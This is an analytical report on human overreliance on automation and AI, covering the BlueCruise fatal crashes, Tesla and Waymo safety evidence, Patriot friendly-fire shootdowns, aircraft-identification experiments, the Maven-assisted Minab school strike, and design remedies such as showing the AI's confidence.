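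DARPA (2022) planned to devote the programme's second phase to mass-casualty events, but by January 2026 that phase was about cybersecurity, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an article by Kitware, one of the contractors. A separate DARPA competition brought medics and casualty-finding technology together in a 2025 exercise (DARPA, 2025).

### How much evidence comes from real disasters?

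Very little of the research on human–AI decisions in disasters took place during an actual disaster. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies, and one of its four categories covers simulation and training. The other categories also include simulations, such as a relief exercise in which people and software agents assigned resources together. Some of the reviewed works are conceptual proposals, although the review's criteria excluded purely theoretical papers.

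The AIDR system, one of the few live examples, sorted social-media posts after an earthquake in Pakistan. Volunteers labelled some of the posts to train it. AIDR had an AUC of 80%, meaning it would rank a relevant post above an irrelevant one 80% of the time. The AUC doesn't show whether responders used the posts well or noticed when the system sorted one wrongly.

Simulations can still show how people behave under pressure. Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people rejected wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% when they had 25. A resident with a day's warning of a flood could also use extra time to spot a wrong prediction, but someone in a smoke-filled corridor would not have that time. Domfeh and Dancy call for tests of AI explanations in live deployments because nobody fully understands how well the explanations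 work under stress.

Wildfire cameras are a practical place to start measuring whether people follow AI warnings when they should. Staff already confirm or dismiss camera alarms as part of their work, and crews or later pictures often show whether there was a fire. If agencies recorded each AI alarm, the staff's decision and the outcome, they could calculate how often staff dismissed real fires and how often they confirmed false alarms. They would also need to count fires that the public reported first, because staff never see an alarm for a fire that the software missed.

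## What happens when a driver is the backup for a car that steers itself?

A driver supervising a car at 70 mph has a few seconds to notice that the car is about to fail, often without an alarm, and take over, whereas staff who check wildfire cameras can look at a picture twice before they send a crew.

The SAE scale sorts automated cars partly by whether the driver or the car watches the road. At Level 2, the driver must watch it the whole time. At Level 3, the car watches it while the system is on, and the driver can look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car also handles its own failures, though only in certain places or conditions, so nobody inside needs to be ready to drive. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers through city streets, but both are Level 2, so their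 drivers have the same duty to watch the road as drivers of much less capable cars.

### How far the car travels first

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

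If v is the car's speed, t the takeover time and a the rate at which the brakes slow the car, then:

Stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

At 70 mph, a car covers about 103 feet (31 metres) every second. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to take over and then brakes firmly on a dry road (a deceleration of about 22.5 feet per second squared), the car travels about 280 feet before the driver acts and another 230 before it stops. A driver who needs ten seconds travels more than 1,000 feet before acting. Many of the experiments used an alarm to signal that people should take over. A Level 2 system that fails to detect a hazard may give no alarm, so the driver can't take over until they look up and recognise the danger.

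### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, adopted its findings on March 31, 2026. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), reconstructs both crashes from data the cars recorded.

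On the evening of February 24, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane, probably with at least some of its rear lights on. The road was straight and lit, and another driver had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The man told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." His car hit the Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

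At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a 23-year-old woman was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The woman's car hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed both of the other drivers, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out. Investigators estimated that the woman's blood alcohol was 0.14–0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis.

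Neither driver braked or steered before the impact, and neither did the cars' safety systems. Assuming an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, the table applies the stopping formula to the distances from which investigators thought the stopped vehicles were visible.

| Crash and speed | Clear view (feet) | Takeover (feet) | Braking (feet) | To spare (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 75 mph | 1,300 | 300 | 270 | 730 |
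| Philadelphia, 71 mph | 520 | 280 | 240 | 0 |
| Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit | 520 | 180 | 100 | 240 |

The San Antonio driver could have stopped in time even if he had looked at his screen for the first six seconds of the approach. In Philadelphia, the car's speed left no margin even for a sober driver with an average takeover time. Another car also hid the stopped vehicles for part of the approach before swerving around them, so the true margin was smaller than the table shows.

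### Why the cars did not brake

Ford programmed BlueCruise's cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but it acts only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the camera and radar identified the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

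Ford faced the same trade-off as an agency setting the threshold for flood warnings. In a Level 2 car, the driver is supposed to deal with the hazards the system misses, so the driver has to know which ones they are. The owner's manual said the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but it did not specifically say that a car traveling above 65 mph would not slow for a stationary vehicle.

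Experience would not have taught drivers this either. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, and it had covered almost 12,000 miles. He had probably watched it slow for moving traffic many times, but he could have learned almost nothing from that about how it responds to a stopped car.

### Why driver monitoring failed

A camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. When these cars were built, the system gave a first alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds, and the timer restarted whenever the driver glanced ahead for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, without an alert.

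The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road for about one second in total, never for longer than 0.4 seconds at a time. His glances at the road reset the timer but were too short for him to recognise that the Honda was not moving. The system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

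Two experiments that the NTSB cites help explain why brief glances were not enough. In the first, people looked briefly at road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. In the second, which used a driving simulator, people who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

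In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A picture from the same camera shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators asked another person, sitting in the same position in an identical model, to look at a phone held near the top of the wheel. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road, because the camera faces the driver and cannot capture what is between the wheel and the windscreen.

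Better driver-monitoring systems already exist. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP gives its top ratings only to cars that can detect phone use and count repeated glances away from the road. These cars must respond when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14–20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. But even these systems can't reliably detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about something else.

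Weak driver monitoring was common when the crashes happened. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in March 2024. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise.

### Was overreliance the cause?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond. It attributed this to distraction, likely by the navigation system, that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver's intoxication. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

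In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol and distracted, likely by her phone. Cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and the distraction stemmed from her relying too much on BlueCruise and misusing it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision not to require the car's speed-limit system to operate with BlueCruise.

Both drivers overrelied on the car in the sense used here, because they did not watch it when it was likely to fail. It is harder to show that trust in BlueCruise caused this. Investigators interviewed neither driver, and people also drive after drinking and use phones in cars without automation. The evidence that trust played a part is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver knew the system, showed no sign of intoxication and kept returning to the screen after two alerts. In Philadelphia, alcohol alone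 might have been enough to cause the crash.

The NTSB's recommendations would help whichever explanation is right. The agency asked Ford to make its driver monitoring count repeated short glances away from the road and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers can currently turn it off, and to limit speeding. Even with the speed-limit system on, drivers could set the car to travel 20 mph over the limit.

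The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to require better monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. The Board did not simply ask drivers to pay more attention in any of its recommendations. In letters dated April 14, it asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days (NTSB, 2026).

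Ford defended its balance between missed hazards and false braking to investigators, saying it believed the balance was consistent with the rest of the industry. But Ford had limited information about how that balance affected safety on the road. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from investigators. The Board therefore also wants new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of serious crashes and record what the automation was doing. NHTSA's defects office also opened an investigation, according to WardsAuto.

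### The federal inquiries into Tesla

NHTSA had already found a similar problem with Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. When it closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on driver engagement with a system that drivers could use in too many situations.

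Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 to add safeguards, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla's FSD software amid safety concerns*. NHTSA then opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem, and was still evaluating the safeguards when the article was published.

A second investigation concerns Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla began removing radar from its system in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. The software is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference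 in three of the nine.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to Newsday. In July, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene. It also demanded records about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of its questions, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

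A driver can see the glare or fog too, but can't tell from that how badly it affects the cameras. The main sign that the system had become less reliable was a warning that came too late or not at all.

The third investigation concerns whether even an attentive driver has time to intervene. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some cars drove through red lights, and at least a few appear to have stopped first and then set off while the light was still red. Others moved into lanes of oncoming traffic, in some cases with little warning. A driver who sees the car stop at a red light has good reason to think it has detected the signal. If it then sets off into the junction, a takeover time of 2.7 seconds may be too long, and a resulting crash would not show that the driver had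 overrelied on the car.

NHTSA had 80 reports of violations by December 2025, according to EVMagz. The agency extended Tesla's deadline for some answers to February 23 because the company still had 8,313 records to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026). The inquiry was still open in March, when the agency upgraded a separate inquiry into visibility, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

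### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla says that Full Self-Driving is much safer than ordinary driving. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using the system "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, displayed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Drawing largely on an investigation by Reuters, they raise four objections:

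- Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a category that includes many milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counts a crash only if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rules use 30.
- Its data arrive over wireless connections, which a severe crash can destroy.

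The mismatch in severity could greatly distort the comparison. If tow-away crashes were twice as common as airbag crashes, a Tesla as safe as the average car would seem to crash half as often. The five-second window probably matters less, since it should include most crashes in which a driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. A 30-second window can also count crashes that the driver caused alone.

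Even a perfect count would not always show what caused a crash. In Katy, Texas, in June 2026, a driver using Full Self-Driving pressed the accelerator to the floor, which overrode the system. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car hit a house at more than 70 mph and killed someone inside. The cause is still under investigation, but the automation may have contributed little to the crash.

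Tesla's figures also measure a human–AI team. They reflect every case in which an attentive driver corrected the car before it could crash, so they can't show how safe the car would be alone. If drivers watched the road less because of a claim of "10x safer", they would weaken one of the safeguards that helped produce that number.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The best evidence suggests that partial automation has not clearly made driving safer. In July 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported that crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars showed no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. By contrast, IIHS has found that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Emergency braking backs up someone who is still driving, so it gives the driver less reason to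 look away than partial automation does.

Studies that the NTSB reviewed found that drivers were more likely to use phones and other devices with partial (Level 2) automation than when driving manually, and that they looked away from the road for longer.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a driver alone fails to respond to one hazard in 1,000, and that relying on automation raises this to five in 1,000. A crash now happens only if the car fails too. If the car misses 10% of hazards, the team fails 0.5 times in 1,000, half as often as the driver did alone. If the car misses 90% of them, the team fails 4.5 times in 1,000. In general, automation helps if

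a × k < 1

where a is the share of hazards that the car misses and k is the factor by which the driver's own failures increase. A car that handles slower traffic well could therefore prevent many ordinary crashes while making crashes into stopped vehicles more likely. The formula assumes that the driver and car fail independently. Fog or glare can impair both at once, which makes the result worse.

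### Taxis without a driver

Level 4 taxis, such as those run by Google's sister company Waymo, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel to supervise. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked road, it can send a question to remote staff. They can answer or suggest a route, but the software still drives and doesn't have to follow their suggestions. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides.

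The safety evidence is much stronger for Waymo's driverless cars than for partial automation. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who included Waymo employees, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims. The reduction was still about 90% compared with newer human-driven cars with modern safety features, so the age of other cars explains little of it.

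These results apply to the places and conditions Waymo has chosen, and the mileage is too small for a reliable comparison of deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles per road death, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one death in 56.7 million miles.

Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm, because a car can endanger people without hitting anyone. The senators' letter cites an April 2026 report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency responders during a shooting.

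Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, with its Cybercab. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who noticed it speeding would have no brake pedal to press. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, Lambert reported that NHTSA was also reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones (*NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

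Passengers still choose whether to get in, but they no longer have to judge each manoeuvre. The company decides where and in what weather its cars are reliable enough to operate, and remote staff decide how to respond to requests for help from the cars. The staff may have only a car's cameras and a few seconds to work out whether a police officer is waving it on or telling it to stop. Regulators have to judge the whole service, so they need to know how far the cars drive as well as how often they crash. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules do not require companies to disclose the miles driven.

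## Can military operators judge when to trust AI that finds targets or flies aircraft?

Soldiers who operate the US Army's Patriot air-defence system can be in much the same position as the driver of a car that steers itself. In its automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017), an account of his 35 years as a psychologist working on such systems. Patriot classified targets by programmed rules rather than machine learning, but its crews still had to judge output they could not fully check.

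### Two friendly aircraft shot down

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry into the first case. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night when a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it got no reply, and the crew fired.

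Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, and the descending Tornado fit them. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew knew little about the friendly aircraft around them.

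According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. The crew's instructors had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had spent little time on false alarms. The American investigation concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), but the British inquiry found fault with the rules themselves.

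Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. In April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile, and the interceptor detected the F/A-18 instead. The extra check failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, that the system would fire automatically.

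Operators at two batteries and a command centre all believed they were seeing an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Their agreement may have been weak evidence of a missile, because they all depended on the same kind of system.

US Patriot units fired on 11 occasions during the invasion, nine times at Iraqi missiles and twice at friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or one fatal mistake for every 20,500 flights. Even a small error rate can make many alarms false, as with flood warnings. If a system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, alongside nine correct ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings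 would be wrong.

The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It did well against missiles, and none of the nine caused any damage. Crews therefore had much better reason to trust Patriot to defend against missiles than to tell friendly aircraft from threats.

### What the Army changed

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked Hawley's laboratory to explain it. Hawley's team found that earlier tests had exposed Patriot's classification errors, but that the Army had not covered them in training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the crews' "rote drills" and recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the second launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them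 to do.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The military had gone from overreliance to disuse in a few weeks, and the change did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

The Army later made more moderate changes, adding oversight of decisions to fire and beginning to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

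Teaching crews simply to distrust the system would also have been dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Experiments with civilians and cadets

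Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how civilians use advice when identifying aircraft. About 9,000 adults in nine countries learned to tell their own side's planes from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden planes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after giving an initial answer, they received advice and could change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

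They also scored each person's background in AI, based on their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

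But the curve shows how often people switched, which is a poor measure of automation bias. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. Just 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about experts. A less prominent but more useful result is that, among people who did badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

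Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians could stand in for the junior personnel who would do such a task, but their later study with Samotin casts doubt on this. In 2025, the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first study. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8% of the easier rounds in which it was wrong, and civilians in 18%. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

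Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates their aversion to AI. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which they were already right and had nothing to change.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but the test left out much of what made Patriot difficult. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a Patriot crew might work for weeks without seeing a serious error, and no cadet was tired or under attack. The two groups also took the test three years apart, so the difference between them may not be due to military training.

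### Measuring a pilot's trust in flight

When an AI flies an aircraft, researchers cannot measure trust by whether the pilot changes an answer, so they have to look for other signs. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines. One that did was Air Combat Evolution, which DARPA began in 2019 to develop AI for dogfights.

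In test flights that DARPA described in 2021, a pilot in the rear seat of a jet trainer managed a simulated battle on a screen. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out an AI's commands, which made the AI appear to be flying the aircraft. Sensors tracked the rear pilot's gaze and physical responses. A pilot who kept looking outside to see what the aircraft was doing presumably trusted the AI less than one who concentrated on the battle.

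Recording how often pilots check the AI comes closer to measuring reliance than a questionnaire does. But a pilot who never checks may be relying sensibly on a good system or neglecting a bad one. To tell which, researchers have to compare how often pilots check when the AI is flying well and when it is flying badly. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) suggests that militaries should monitor operators as well as their AI, as some carmakers monitor drivers. The BlueCruise crashes show that such monitoring can wrongly count a glance as attention.

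The programme's best-known results are about how well the AI flew. In 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In 2023 AI flew a modified F-16 in real manoeuvres against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA reported in 2024 that the safety pilots on board had never needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI could fly safely under test conditions, but it also means the pilots got no practice at recognising when the AI was about to fail.

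### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, combines satellite images and other data to help staff find and choose targets. People then decide whether to strike. US forces used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

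On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). An investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek.

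The causes of the strike are less certain, because the explanations come from press reports that rely on officials. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. Bloomberg's sources blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a summary by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline of that partisan newsletter goes further than its text, which lists AI as one of several causes. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings.

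*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in it.

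If Maven did recommend the school and an officer approved it, that would be overreliance by definition, but it would not show that the officer trusted Maven too much. Even a sceptical officer would have found nothing wrong by checking the recommendation against the same outdated images. If somebody had warned that the building was a school, the important failure may have been that the warning did not reach the officer or did not persuade them. Settling this would require the Pentagon to disclose what the officer saw and what other information was available.

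### How long could anyone look at each target?

A day has 1,440 minutes. If one officer at a time approved 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get 86 seconds. Other staff can share the work of checking targets beforehand:

Staff time per target = people on duty × 1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000

Kahn and colleagues cite a report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. The table assumes that half of the staff are on duty at any time and do nothing but check targets.

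| Total staff | On duty | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 100 | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 24 hours |

These figures are only illustrations, since the forces striking Iran may have had many more than 20 people checking targets. They are also based on all the checking taking place on the day, though planners may well have chosen many of the first targets long before the war. With 30 days to prepare, even ten people on duty could have spent about seven hours on each target. But the earlier they finished checking a building, the more time there was for its use to change before the strike.

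A final check of each target against a recent image would address that problem. Checking 1,000 targets at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work, which seven people could do in one 12-hour shift. The pace of the strikes therefore did not make such a check impossible, provided that recent images existed and the people checking them could recognise a school.

### Could AI make targeting more accurate?

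Software can compare far more images and records than a human team can, and fatigue does not affect it. It could detect that a building on an old target list now has a playground, or flag a site that nobody has photographed for years. A commander who refused such help might kill more civilians by mistake.

The evidence from the 18th Airborne Corps is too weak to support this argument. It shows that Maven let a small team match a large one, which is a gain in efficiency. Any improvement in accuracy depends largely on whether commanders use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

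Critics reply that review becomes a formality under time pressure. Hawley saw this with Patriot, and concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In the experiment by Rastogi and others, people also rejected fewer wrong predictions when they had less time.

The important decision may also come before any operator sees a target. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an operator could follow the procedure carefully and still approve many wrong targets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes a related point about design, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once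 a military has fielded a system. ARI wants independent evidence, before the government awards a contract, of where a system can be trusted.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The department revised the directive in January 2023, and Kahn and colleagues still cited it in May 2026.

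The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships from sudden attack are exempt from this review.

These rules mainly concern weapons that can select and attack targets themselves. A cruise missile that flies to a target people have chosen is not such a weapon, even if software suggested the target. The strike on Minab could therefore have complied with the directive even if the person who approved it had barely looked at the evidence. The law of war separately requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military.

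Hawley's experience suggests that a general requirement for human judgement can have little effect. Air-defence units had worked for about 20 years under a similar rule that required "positive human control" without clearly defining it. Officials would say a system met this requirement even when it had little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Civilian laws on human oversight have the same problem.

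A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides how much training is enough.

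## What helps people rely on AI when they should and only then?

States that follow the declaration on military AI still have to decide what to teach in training. Training is only one way to help people judge an AI's output. Designers can also show the AI's confidence or explain its answers. They can make people decide before they see the AI's advice, warn them about doubtful answers, or send some cases to a person instead of the AI.

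Many of these remedies make people more sceptical in general, which reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Let w be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, g the rise in people's accuracy on those cases, and h the fall in their accuracy when the AI is right. A remedy improves overall accuracy if

w × g > (1 − w) × h

If the AI is wrong in 25% of cases, g must be more than three times h. If it is wrong in 5%, g must be more than 19 times h. A remedy that works with a poor AI can therefore do harm with a good one, even if people respond to it in the same way. That harm may still be acceptable if the errors the remedy prevents are much worse than those it causes.

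### Showing the AI's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They asked 126 volunteers whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The volunteers answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

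When the scores shown with the AI's answers were accurate, averaging 70%, the advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain fell to 7.2 points when the scores were inflated to an average of 80%, because people followed more wrong advice, and to 6.5 points when they were deflated to 60%, because people rejected more correct advice. Only about a quarter of the people who saw inflated or deflated scores noticed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much accurate scores help compared with no scores, because every group saw scores.

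*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared people who saw the AI's confidence with people who did not. Those who saw it overrelied less but underrelied more, and their performance did not improve. People who misjudged their own accuracy were also poor at deciding when to rely on the AI, whether or not its confidence was accurate. People need a good estimate of both their own accuracy and the AI's, because someone with a 50% chance of being right should follow an AI that is 70% confident, but someone with a 90% chance should not.

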